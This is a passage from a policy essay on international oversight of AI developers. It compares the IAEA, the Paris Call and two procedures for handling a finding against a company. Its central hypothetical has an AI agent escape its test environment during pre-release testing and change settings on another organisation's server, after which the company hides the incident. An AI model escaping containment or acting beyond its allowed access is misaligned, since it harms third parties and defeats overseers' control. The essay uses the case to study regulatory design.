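Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA has expert staff and decades of experience, but governments still shift blame onto it. In June 2025 its board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA and accused the agency's director of preparing the way for the attacks. The bombing probably contributed more to the break than the finding did, but inspectors' credibility clearly depends partly on what powerful states do with their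 reports.

Companies have been willing to sign international promises that leave them in control. By 10 November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call, which promises mechanisms for shutting models down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the call lacked means of enforcement. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic statement of the same date, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Agreeing to such statements requires little of a company, so it is a poor guide to how the company would treat an inspector with the power to stop a release.

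### One finding, two procedures

Suppose an American company sells an AI agent that hospitals use to manage their computer networks. During a test before its release, the agent escaped its test environment and changed settings on another organisation's server. The company released the agent without telling anyone what had happened. A regulator in another country, where many hospitals use the agent, wants to suspend sales for three months and fine the company $50 million.

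In one version of events, the regulator learns of the test and announces both penalties the same day. It says only that the company hid a serious failure. The company hears this from journalists and replies that the regulator has misunderstood a routine test and wants to help a local competitor. Hospitals lose access to the agent within days. An American senator calls the decision an attack on American technology. An engineer who saw the test knows the accusation is true, but she stays quiet because agreeing would look like siding with a foreign government against her colleagues.

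In the other version, the engineer complains to an independent panel of experts, whose findings the foreign regulator has agreed to consider. The panel cannot fine anyone. It spends 10 days checking that the complaint is serious and 30 days examining records and repeating the test. The company has 14 days to answer a draft. A week later the panel publishes its finding, its reasons and the company's reply, and the regulator takes another 30 days to decide on the same suspension and fine. The whole process takes

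$$10+30+14+7+30=91 \text{ days}.$$

The company can still attack the regulator, but it also has to explain to its staff and customers why the panel's published reasons are wrong. The company's right of reply could also reveal a mistake. If the server turned out to be its own, the panel could correct the draft before anyone made a public accusation. Anthropic objected to the Fable 5 order partly because the government's letter gave no details, and a written finding would have met that objection.

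The second procedure changes the complainant, the investigator, the explanation, the company's rights and the timing. Even if it provoked much less resistance, the comparison wouldn't show which change was responsible. Research supports some of the supposed benefits better than others.

| Feature | Supposed benefit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint from inside the country | The public accepts the penalty more readily | Tested in surveys about EU sanctions, not AI |
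| Assessment by independent experts | The public accepts the penalty more readily | Tested in the six-country experiment, not on AI |
| Complaint from inside, or expert assessment | Blame shifting works less well | Tested, but the evidence is inconclusive |
| Investigators whom the company doesn't choose or pay | More truthful findings | Tested on factories, together with repeat measurements |
| Right of reply | The accused complies more willingly | Inferred from studies of fair treatment, which did not isolate this right |
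| Published reasons | Staff and users believe the finding | Inferred |
| Separate bodies for findings and penalties | The accused has less reason to attack the experts | Inferred |

Even the tested benefits may not extend to executives, because a chief executive facing a three-month suspension has a financial reason to resist whoever made the complaint.

### What the slower procedure costs

Hospitals would keep using the agent for the 91 days. If it had a 0.1% chance of causing a serious incident on any given day, the chance of at least one incident in that time would be

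$$1-0.999^{91}\approx 0.087,$$

or nearly 9%. A regulator could reduce this risk by ordering the company to switch off the agent's ability to change settings until the panel reports. That would be less disruptive than a full suspension, but it would still be a foreign order made before the company had a full hearing. A short expiry date might make it easier to accept.

Any review deadline also needs a rule for what happens if the investigators miss it. A bill by Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible extension of another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would prevent an overworked agency from keeping a safe model off the market indefinitely, but it could also allow a dangerous model to be released before its review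 is finished.

Publishing reasons is difficult when the evidence is dangerous. A full account of how the agent escaped could help criminals cause another escape. The panel could publish its conclusion and show the evidence only to the company and a few reviewers with security clearance. But hospital managers and most of the company's staff would have to trust the experts without seeing the evidence, which removes much of the benefit of giving reasons.

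The panel also depends on the company for test records and access to the model. If it has no legal powers and the company refuses, it can do little more than report the refusal. The engineer's evidence would help, but perhaps only five people saw the original test, so the company might easily work out who had complained even if her name were kept secret. She would need legal protection against dismissal, which the foreign regulator could not provide in the United States.

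The experts would become targets as well. Many people who understand advanced AI models have worked for a developer, have received money from the same donors or have friends at the companies, and METR and the UN panel have faced attacks over such ties. An oversight panel could publish its members' interests before it takes cases, and let a company object to a member at the start, as parties to an arbitration can. A company could abuse this right by objecting to whoever knew most about its models, so someone else would have to decide whether each objection was fair.
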